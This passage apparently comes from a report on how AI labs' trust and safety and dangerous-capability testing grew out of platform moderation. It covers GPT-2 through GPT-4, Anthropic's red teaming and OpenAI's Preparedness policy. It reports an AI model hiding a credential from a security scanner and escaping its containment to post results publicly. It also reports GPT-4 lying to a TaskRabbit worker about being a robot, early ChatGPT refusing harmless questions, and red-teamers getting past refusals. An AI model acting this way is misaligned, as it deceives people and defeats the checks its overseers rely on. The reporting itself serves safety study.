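The company made this estimate only after the problem had become public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. While these crises were happening, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

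Gaps in AI labs' safeguards more likely come from platform trust and safety's habit of judging one item at a time than from a list of harms copied from social media. The list cannot be the whole explanation, because social platforms have rules on self-harm and OpenAI had owned a classifier for it since 2022. A classifier can recognise a message about suicide and still miss a user who has spent weeks being told that he has discovered a new kind of mathematics, since no single message has to break a rule. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

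The labs also copied the platforms' use of contractors abroad. Just Security cites a 2023 TIME investigation into a firm in Kenya whose workers labelled tens of thousands of pieces of text for OpenAI, some describing child abuse, murder and torture. The journalist Karen Hao, who met workers OpenAI had contracted in Kenya, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that the company wanted them to help build a content moderation filter for its GPT models as it tried to sell the models more widely.

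### Is training a model a kind of moderation?

In a talk at Harvard in March 2024, available in Iyer's *Transcript* (2024), Willner argued that AI training shares moderation's faults as well as its tools, because the main method for making chatbots behave well depends on content classification.

He began with why moderation works badly. He thinks sorting content according to a platform's values is much harder than choosing those values, although people argue about the choice. The difficulty with breastfeeding photographs on Facebook, he said, was getting moderators to distinguish them consistently from other nudity; whether mothers should be able to post them was not a very interesting policy question. Moderators can only use a few pages of rules, they get tired and bored, and they don't share a common sense. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, it gave the moderators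 a list of things to remove and told them to remove anything else that was "sexually explicit". They began taking down photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

One of Willner's examples concerns the databases of known child abuse images. Facebook asked twelve employees, who had been reporting such images for a year, to independently sort material into what they would and would not report to NCMEC. They agreed only about 40% of the time.

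This figure may sound worse than it is. Willner did not explain how he calculated it, but he probably meant that all twelve reviewers agreed on about 40% of the images. He can't have meant that the average pair of reviewers agreed on 40%, because with two options, even a six-six split leaves 45% of the pairs in agreement. If each reviewer were independently right about 93% of the time, all twelve would be right on about 40% of the images (0.93¹² ≈ 0.4). Some images are much harder than others, so the real reviewers probably agreed on the clear cases and did far worse on the rest.

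The same weakness can enter an AI model through its training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. In another version, an AI model does the judging. Either way, someone has to decide what counts as a good answer, and a person or a program has to apply that decision to many examples. Errors in applying it then become errors in the model's behaviour. Willner added that the other ways of controlling a chatbot's output mostly consist of moderating what users type and what the model answers.

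He gave an example from the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had taught the model not to help plan violence or describe it graphically, so it would not give users facts about sharks or bears. The moderators in India who removed the couples holding hands had made much the same mistake, applying a rule far more widely than its writers intended. OpenAI was still working on this problem in 2025. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post by Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, describing a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach.

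Willner's argument is persuasive about how a model behaves, but less so about what it can do. When a model learns to solve equations or write programs, a computer can often check the answer without anyone interpreting a policy. Reviewers can also judge only the answers they see, and a refusal doesn't show what the model could have answered. Expertise in classification therefore gave trust and safety staff an obvious role in training models to refuse, but no particular reason to find out what the models could do if they didn't refuse.

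They did test new models for abilities that were useful in their own work. Willner's team got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and one of the first things it tried was using the model as a moderator. Within a week or two, he and a couple of engineers had GPT-4 reading a written policy and sorting content, and more than 90% of its decisions matched the ones he would have made. Comparing that figure with the human reviewers' 40% overstates GPT-4's lead, because two people who were each right 93% of the time would agree with each other in only about 87% of cases, and because the two figures came from different material.

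The results OpenAI published a year later were more modest. According to Just Security, they showed that GPT-4 performed about as well as lightly trained people but worse than experienced moderators. OpenAI also emphasised speed, since a policy team could revise a rule and see the effects within hours. It encouraged trust and safety staff elsewhere to try the method.

### The launch that some safety staff missed

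OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview". Hao and Warzel (2023) report in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an article in The Atlantic, that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise ChatGPT had launched. Others bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

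An error of that size matters a great deal to a trust and safety team, because the number of users largely determines how many reports it receives and how many reviewers it needs. OpenAI's team was already small. Hao and Warzel write that in the strained period that followed, some of its members had to stop working on other kinds of abuse to concentrate on one pressing issue, and some employees struggled with their mental health.

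Earlier launches had also been hectic. The Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* summarises a podcast conversation between Willner and Todor Markov, a researcher who built moderation tools at OpenAI, about their work. The podcast is for people who do similar jobs at platforms. They had to stop the image generator DALL-E from drawing penises on the day it launched. They also thought about large questions, such as how to make an alien intelligence seem friendly.

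Hao, drawing on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees, said that ChatGPT's success had driven two groups at the company further apart (Hendrix, 2023, *The Saga at OpenAI*). One group saw a remarkable commercial opportunity. The other, which included people who feared that AI could threaten human existence, saw users doing unexpected and sometimes abusive things and concluded that development should slow down.

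Trust and safety staff routinely deal with abuse of popular new products. In Hao's account, however, people worried about catastrophe were the ones who treated that abuse as a warning about later systems. Hao portrays the trust and safety staff as overworked and hardly shows them taking part in the argument. This is weak evidence about what they thought, because they may have had no common view or been less willing to talk to journalists.

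Willner moved to an advisory role in July 2023. He said he had to choose between an intense job and his young children, according to The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI's trust and safety head steps down*. OpenAI spent months looking for a successor. It appears to have quietly given up after Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive that November, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (2024).

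### Bioweapons next to hate speech

French-Owen gives his impression of OpenAI's safety work in the following two years. He found more of it than he thought readers of the company's critics would expect, with more attention to "practical" risks than to "theoretical" ones. The practical risks he listed were hate speech, abuse, manipulation of political biases, help with biological weapons, self-harm and prompt injection (hijacking a model with instructions hidden in the material it reads). The theoretical ones were an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and power-seeking AI. He wrote that some people worked on the theoretical risks, but these risks were not the focus.

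French-Owen worked on Codex, OpenAI's coding product, not on safety. The company grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while he was there, and he calls his account a little window into a big place. This makes it a poor basis for estimating how many people worked on each risk.

Even so, his practical list includes biological weapons. A moderation team sees hate speech and self-harm every day but could wait years for a case of a user making a biological weapon. By 2025, at least one engineer nonetheless saw preparing for such a case as ordinary safety work. This doesn't show that trust and safety staff had put it on the list, because OpenAI had already had a Preparedness team for more than a year.

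### What a career history can't show

There is good evidence that AI companies use the platforms' methods and hired people who knew those methods, but it is harder to show that these people brought the methods with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the law required OpenAI to look for child exploitation material, so it would have had to do this even if it had hired no one from Facebook. Markov, who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4, was a deep learning researcher with degrees in statistics and symbolic systems, according to the Integrity Institute's *GPT4*.

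A better sign of transfer is a resemblance too specific to arise by chance. In engineering, French-Owen mentions that OpenAI had an in-house version of TAO, the system Facebook built to store the connections between its users and their posts. In trust and safety, the clearest case is Willner's work with GPT-4. After years of writing rules for human moderators, he wrote rules for the model to follow and compared its decisions with his own.

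The evidence is thinnest for the claim that platform veterans also brought a habit of waiting for harm. Biographies list people's employers but don't record what they argued in meetings. Willner said little in his talk about the new risks of AI models, but he said they were real and that others had covered them well. Klein's team at Anthropic investigates actual misuse and also tries to find new ways around the company's safeguards before abusers do. OpenAI likewise says in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it responds to patterns of misuse "as they emerge" and that experts try to make its models cause harm before it deploys them.

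### Safeguards, safety systems and other new names

The name "trust and safety" has become less prominent at Anthropic. The Org, a directory of company staff, lists Vinay Rao as Anthropic's Head of Trust and Safety from September 2023, and he later became Head of Safeguards. The engineering advertisement still includes the old name in brackets, as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". Rao has since left for ROOST, which builds free tools for safety teams.

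OpenAI does trust and safety work under several names. It has a Child Safety Team and publishes regular reports on malicious users, such as *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which covers romance scams and covert influence operations. Johannes Heidecke oversaw the work on vulnerable users in 2025 as head of safety systems. He had left by August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*.

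That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts could both be accurate if several specialists under one manager still count as a team. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, in Tom's Guide, describes a wider reorganisation that moved some responsibility for safety closer to the people developing the models.

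## What happened when OpenAI forecast misuse and then watched real use?

In February 2019, three years before Dave Willner became its head of trust and safety, OpenAI held back a language model because people might misuse it. In March 2022 it described how people had misused that model's successor. This is the best-documented case of an AI company forecasting misuse and later comparing the forecast with real use.

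### "Deep fakes for text"

The model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening a user gave it. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news story featuring a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, though users often needed several attempts to get a passage that good.

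OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. It also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate". OpenAI published only a much smaller version of the model.

Most of what is known about the reasons for the decision comes from Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered describing GPT-2 as "deep fakes for text" and hearing that OpenAI shouldn't release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. That winter he generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. His colleagues became much more worried after he posted the samples for them. Another employee mentioned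 the misinformation on Facebook during the 2016 and 2018 elections. The early attention to influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway public opinion, thus owed a good deal to recent problems on a social network.

OpenAI also wanted to set an example. In 2018 some of its staff contributed to a report on malicious uses of AI, which discussed whether researchers should delay publishing some of their work. Cameron thought the field would not be ready to change its publication habits five years later if it didn't change them while the stakes were low. He and others noticed a Google blog post that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar model. They expected other laboratories to publish such models in the usual way, and wanted to raise the issue first.

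### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with a model about 8% as large as the full one. In May it began to call this approach "staged release". Shevlane describes it as a feedback loop, in which OpenAI watched how people used one size before deciding about the next. In August OpenAI still planned to publish the full model within a few months, but it said malicious use of the third size, or a finding by one of its four research partners, could change the plan.

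One of those partners, at Cornell University, tested how convincing the text was. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. The study resembled a capability assessment, with a baseline and some effort to get good results from the model.

It could not show whether propagandists would want the model. Clark (2024), who helped write the 2019 announcement, looked back on the episode in *Import AI 375*. He recalls that he and his colleagues asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, although very few organisations had OpenAI's skills. In his view, much of the disruptive misuse came only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. He also regrets that they ran no experiment to support some of their predictions, including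 the one about impersonation.

Staged release briefly delayed public access to this kind of model. Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced it. Some researchers built their own versions because OpenAI wouldn't give them the original, and Clark suspects that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published it. He cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and puts the cost five years later at about $250, so no laboratory could have kept such a model scarce for long.

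### Access that OpenAI could withdraw

OpenAI also couldn't undo any stage of the GPT-2 release. It could withhold the next larger model, but people who had already downloaded the smaller ones would still have them.

In June 2020 OpenAI therefore let developers use its next model, GPT-3, without giving them a copy. They sent text to OpenAI's computers and received text back. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed the revenue, but it also argued that this was safer, because it could not predict what people would do with GPT-3 and could cut off anyone who misused it. It began with a limited group of customers and reviewed each application before launch, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it.

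This arrangement depends on the company keeping control of the model. In 2022, Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first letting people use it on the company's servers. Somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a system in stages and correcting it based on real use. With GPT-3, the company could observe and stop at least some of the misuse.

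### Medical spam and racist role-play

After 21 months, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which explains that the company had first aimed its rules and detection systems at the dangers its research had led it to expect. These included misleading political content written with GPT-3 and malware written with Codex, its model for programming.

OpenAI had since "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. It had failed to anticipate some of these, and had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common. Its two examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. The company admitted that it had responded more slowly where it had no clear policy.

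The two examples were probably different kinds of mistake. Spam was on the 2019 list, so OpenAI anticipated it but misjudged how common it would be. The list did not cover racist role-play as clearly. It included abusive posts on social media, but those have a target or an audience, while a role-play may be read only by the user who asked for it.

OpenAI first regarded long texts as the main danger, because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It therefore limited how much GPT-3 could write at once. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. By 2022 it believed that short posts might be the greater risk, because they could spread misleading content or draw attention to it.

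OpenAI based the limit on evidence from real cases, though people sometimes describe what happened as a failure of speculation. It had studied how human propagandists worked and assumed that people with a language model would work the same way. A trust and safety team that relied on past cases could easily have made the same mistake.

The eight people who signed the post worked on policy and safety research. Miles Brundage, the first author, later headed policy research, and Jan Leike later helped lead the team working on the long-term risks of superhuman AI. Willner, who had taken charge of trust and safety only the month before, was not an author. OpenAI was forecasting misuse before it had a trust and safety department, and the forecasters themselves reported that they had been partly wrong.

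### How badly did the forecast miss?

OpenAI did not say how many of the hundreds were spammers, how many were propagandists, or how many it had failed to catch. The ranking of dangers may therefore have been less wrong than it looks. Competent propagandists try to avoid notice, so they may be harder to catch than people selling fake cures, who have to reach a lot of people. OpenAI was also reviewing applications before launch, which may have kept propagandists away and made the forecast look worse than it was.

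Influence operations did occur. They were the subject of another forecast in 2023, and OpenAI's regular reports on malicious users now cover them. Clark concluded in 2024 that everything on the 2019 list had happened, but mostly with much better systems, much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far was mass-producing low-quality content to make money online, which was not on the list and which a moderator might not count as abuse.

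He concludes that forecasters who understand the technology can often predict what will happen, but have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. This made him wary of strict policies that depend on one picture of the future, such as requiring a licence to develop AI. He still supported the 2019 announcement's recommendation that governments measure what AI systems can do as they improve. These positions are consistent because testing what a model can do now doesn't require forecasting when people will misuse it.

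OpenAI meanwhile relied less on checks before launch. In October 2022 it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval, according to the change log in its *Usage policies*. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. It released ChatGPT three weeks later.

### The case for learning from mistakes

OpenAI concluded in 2022 that deploying models had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had defended a general version of this view in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that learning from errors usually makes a society safer than trying to prevent them all.

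He distinguished two strategies, anticipation and resilience. In anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his description of resilience as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". A government that bans a drug until its maker has proved it safe relies on anticipation. A drug industry that can quickly develop a treatment for a new disease provides resilience.

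Wildavsky's argument starts from the premise that people can imagine many dangers but can't tell in advance which are real. Every precaution against an imaginary danger uses money and attention that would have helped with the real ones. A ban on trying things also prevents the small mistakes people would have learned from. He borrowed an analogy from the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations living in a stable climate were less able to survive a sudden extreme than those used to fluctuation.

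He added that wealth protects people because it pays for doctors, better food and recovery from disasters. An expensive safety rule can therefore cause deaths. From this he drew the test that a regulation should save more people than it kills, according to *Risks in the Modern World* from CEI, an American free-market think tank.

OpenAI's limit on length fits his argument well, because it restricted every customer to prevent one predicted danger and did little good. A general ability to notice misuse and close accounts did help against the medical spammers, and it worked whether or not anyone had predicted the offence.

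### Errors that nobody can take back

Trial and error works only if somebody notices the error, survives it and can tell others. *Carrying the Fire* points out that Wildavsky took for granted a functioning society, with markets that pass on information and institutions that keep a record of what went wrong. He accepted exceptions, and the publisher's summary of his book notes his view that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years before that book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

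So someone can accept Wildavsky's whole argument and still want a dangerous model tested before release. The disagreement is about which AI harms people can recover from.

Medical spam surprised OpenAI, but catching the first spammers late did little harm because each message does limited damage, the pattern soon becomes visible, and closing the account stops it. If a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, the user can keep a copy, so closing the account the next day doesn't stop them from using it. The attack might come a year later, and investigators might never connect it with the conversation. A company that waited for such a case before correcting its safeguards would be too late to prevent the catastrophe.

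The record from 2020 to 2022 therefore supports iterative deployment for harms that are small, quickly visible and reversible. It provides little evidence about other harms, because GPT-3 was too weak to give expert help with a weapon.

Wildavsky's side can fairly reply that anyone who wants to stop a technology can call its dangers irreversible, and that the claim is hard to disprove beforehand. Some people who worried about GPT-2 feared lasting damage to public trust, but five years later Clark judged that "the internet still has integrity". An exception for irreversible harm needs some evidence that the harm is possible. For a weapon, testing the model's capabilities can provide part of that evidence. Testing is less burdensome than a ban and doesn't require waiting until someone is harmed.

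### Who was GPT-2's caution for?

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, will arrive. If it comes as a sudden jump, developers can only practise for that moment, by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2 but now expected a series of gradual improvements, in which "the way to make the next system safe" is to learn from the current one.

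Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI before 2025, objected publicly. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, Fortune, 2025) reports that he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it had foreshadowed that approach. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said none of this had rested on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He was more worried about the implication for later models. In his reading, the new text treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

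Shevlane's interviews predate the quarrel by several years, which makes them better evidence than either side's recollections in 2025. They support Brundage on the main point. The employees talked about elections, fake news and rapid progress, and none of those reasons depends on a sudden jump in capability. Clark also remembers seeing steady improvement from smaller models to larger ones and imagining GPT-2's successors. But OpenAI was right that the decision was partly meant as practice. Cameron said it was partly symbolic and that he was thinking of future models.

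The objection came from Brundage, first author of the 2022 post, which is the best evidence that forecasts of misuse go wrong. He evidently didn't conclude from it that a company should wait for proof of harm.

OpenAI's 2025 text is less one-sided than the passage about GPT-2. In it, OpenAI says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. It also says that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might test them in secure settings or limit them to trusted users. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always change so little from one release to the next.

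The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agreed with releasing models in steps for now, but only if the company also uses the steps to work out when to stop. He thought the fears about GPT-2 looked silly only in hindsight, since nobody knew at the time what its effect would be. He went too far in claiming that OpenAI could have turned GPT-2 off if the fears had proved right, though it could have done so with GPT-3.

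### A pause in 2026

A later case shows how much iterative deployment depends on limited access. In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a new model that could work by itself for very long periods, and watched what it did. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model did things that none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had revealed. When a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, it split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces later so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

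OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity and restored limited access.

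This is good evidence that tests before deployment miss things, as the 2022 post also found. The mistakes were tolerable because the users were OpenAI's own staff and the company could switch the model off, but it couldn't undo everything. Staff had told the model to post the results of one experiment only to the company's internal chat. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in the software meant to contain it, then posted the results to a public website as well. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

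## Who built the first assessments of dangerous capabilities at the labs?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, five months after describing how people misused GPT-3. That month Dave Willner's trust and safety team got access to the model and tried using it to moderate content. OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts to find out what harm the model could do.

More than 50 experts helped test GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) and industry trust and safety. OpenAI chose the fields partly because earlier AI systems had shown problems in them and partly because users were increasingly interested in them, so experience of real use influenced even these tests. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts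 favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about.

The experts could use an early version with few safeguards, which made it less likely that a refusal would hide an ability.

### Weapons questions and search engines

One group of tests covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making the information less accurate. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would be most useful to people without formal scientific training.

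The testers also found serious weaknesses in GPT-4's answers, which were often too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained errors that could have delayed or ruined an attempt. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong. The testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI judged that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to get.

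The testers used the search engines as a baseline, but OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or any scores. Its results on ordinary rule-breaking were much more exact: GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, according to OpenAI. Classifiers and reviewers can count forbidden answers much as they count forbidden posts, but OpenAI had no comparable measure of help with developing a weapon.

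Other specialists tested computer hacking and found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough, but was poor at writing code to exploit them. A tester in chemistry connected the model to a literature search, a database of molecules and a few other tools, and it found chemicals for sale that resembled a leukaemia drug. The drug was a harmless choice, but OpenAI warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The test showed that a model's abilities depend partly on the tools people give it.

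### Could GPT-4 survive on its own?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. OpenAI called this risk speculative. The idea came from a theoretical argument that money, computing power and continued operation would be useful to an AI system with almost any goal. A trust and safety team could not have found it in user reports, because no user had complained of a chatbot copying itself.

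ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers tested whether this program, with a rented server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. They gave it tasks such as sending a deceptive email to a particular person, installing another language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

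In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

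Despite this, ARC found the model ineffective at surviving and spreading by itself. The finding was preliminary because ARC could not train GPT-4 further for the tasks and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgement would require tests with both the further training and the final version, but it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without them.

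OpenAI also asked people with good records in forecasting competitions how the launch might affect competition between AI companies. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and announcing it more quietly would each reduce the pressure to race. No classifier could detect this kind of harm in a conversation, because no user would have done anything wrong.

### Who did what on GPT-4

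OpenAI's technical report on the model (2023) lists what each employee worked on. Lama Ahmad led the expert testing, which OpenAI counts as evaluation. Sarah Shoker is the only person listed for testing related to weapons proliferation and national security. Willner and his colleagues are listed under deployment, for writing policy, monitoring use and responding to abuse.

No one listed under trust and safety is also listed under Shoker's heading. But at least five of the nine people who monitored and responded to abuse also tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, and Willner contributed to the system card. So trust and safety staff helped examine the model, though they apparently didn't take part in the tests of weapons knowledge.

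Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger led the work on the system card. Both were policy researchers, but they knew a good deal about ordinary misuse. They had signed the 2022 post about misuse of GPT-3, and Krueger had run the earlier tests on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The credits don't show who first proposed each test, so a moderator may have suggested one that a researcher then carried out.

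### Anthropic's 150 hours with biologists

Anthropic began similar work in early 2023. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts over six months. It does not name the experts or give their number.

Anthropic said it did the work for national security reasons. Researchers had warned that AI models might gain dangerous abilities in this area, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised the subject in Senate testimony. Five days before publishing its findings, Anthropic had joined White House commitments to test for risks in areas including biology and cybersecurity. It also expected the work to contribute to long-term AI safety, and thought similar methods might later help with dangers such as deception by AI systems.

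The experts and Anthropic's staff first defined which information was dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's help would need to be. They did this because one alarming answer is rarely enough to cause harm, since an attacker usually has to combine many correct pieces. Moderators, by contrast, typically judge one post or message at a time.

The experts then learned to get past the model's refusals. They worked through a private interface without the trust and safety monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic used on its public service. Those tools would presumably have flagged or interrupted much of their work.

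The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, often in some areas but infrequently in most. Larger models were more capable, and Anthropic expected access to tools to increase the danger. Anthropic thought the effect on a real attacker was probably small in 2023 but growing fast, and that the risk could become real within two to three years if developers did nothing.

Anthropic's assessment relied mostly on expert judgement. The company had not yet measured how much faster someone would work with a model than with a search engine, and called this an important next experiment. The timing it predicted has held up fairly well, since several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that new models would help novices. This is evidence about what models could do, but it doesn't show that one had helped anybody carry out an attack.

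The sessions also led Anthropic to add safeguards to its public model. Changes in training reduced harmful answers, and classifiers made it harder to collect the many expert-level details an attacker would need. Classifiers are a standard trust and safety tool, but here specialists worked out what the classifiers should look for without waiting for a real attacker.

Vinay Rao became Anthropic's Head of Trust and Safety in September 2023, about eight months after this testing began, so he can't have started it. But the company already had people or systems enforcing its rules, as the description of the private interface shows.

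### "Early warning" signs in 2025

By March 2025, Anthropic had a permanent Frontier Red Team that tests its models for threats to national security. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers a year of this work and four model releases, and describes far more measurement than in 2023.

Claude had gone from solving less than a quarter to nearly all of a set of hacking puzzles for high-school competitions. On a harder set, it solved about a third within five attempts, up from about 5% a year earlier. A model can do well on such puzzles if its training text included the solutions, so Anthropic wrote new ones as a check.

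It also worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 computers. Claude could not break through these by itself. When the researchers gave it custom software tools, it carried out an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed a test of solving laboratory problems in biology. Claude scored below leading virologists on it, but comfortably above them a year later. Anthropic also ran small trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude seemed to do better than those with only the internet, but even the best plan written with Claude's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

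Anthropic called these results "early warning" signs and judged that its models were still below the thresholds for substantially higher risk. Models' cybersecurity capabilities then advanced quickly, and in 2026 OpenAI's Astra reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold.

Some of this testing was beyond any private company. The US National Nuclear Security Administration itself examined Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons, in a classified setting, because the subject was sensitive. Anthropic also argued that such work let it develop AI faster, because setting plans and thresholds in advance allowed it to proceed with more confidence. If so, even a company that doesn't expect a catastrophe could have a commercial reason to do some of this work.

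### Three teams at OpenAI

TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) summarises a report by The Information that OpenAI had stopped looking for Willner's successor and was replacing his division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on deploying current models safely. Preparedness would assess the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones. Superalignment would try to ensure that AI more intelligent than people still did what people intended.

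"Replacing" is probably too simple a description. OpenAI had announced Superalignment in July 2023, the month Willner stepped down, and the GPT-4 credits suggest that his division had never been responsible for weapons testing. Only Safety Systems seems to have taken over much of the division's work.

Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, explained in his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* how the work was divided among three teams. Superalignment worried about bad AI systems harming people, Safety Systems about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, and Preparedness about bad people using AI to do harm. He described the last two teams almost identically, but their time frames differed. Preparedness was to measure what malicious people could do with AI now and forecast how that would change.

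TechYes (2023) reported that Mądry was on leave from MIT, where he directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning. Lilian Weng, who ran Safety Systems until 2024, had led applied research on the deployment of GPT-4. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, according to TNW. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led Superalignment, were AI researchers. None of the five is known to have come from platform moderation.

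At least one member of Mądry's team probably had experience in trust and safety. Mądry mentioned a colleague called Todor, and the only Todor in the GPT-4 credits is Todor Markov, who had built OpenAI's moderation tools.

Governments also had some influence on the timing. OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 alongside its contributions to the British government's AI Safety Summit, and said the team would develop a policy to complement the company's existing work on risk.

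### How the first Preparedness Framework worked

In December 2023 OpenAI published the policy the new team was to carry out. It tracked four kinds of risk, each rated low, medium, high or critical. The table summarizes what counted as high in each category and shows what OpenAI did with the category when it revised the policy in April 2025.

| Risk tracked in 2023 | What counted as high | After the 2025 revision |
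|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Developing valuable attacks on well-protected systems without human help, or carrying out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Still tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or enabling someone with basic training to create a threat | Chemical and biological still tracked; radiological and nuclear moved to a research list |
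| Persuasion | Being as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | On neither list |
| Model autonomy | Completing open-ended AI research tasks that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Self-improvement still tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to the research list |

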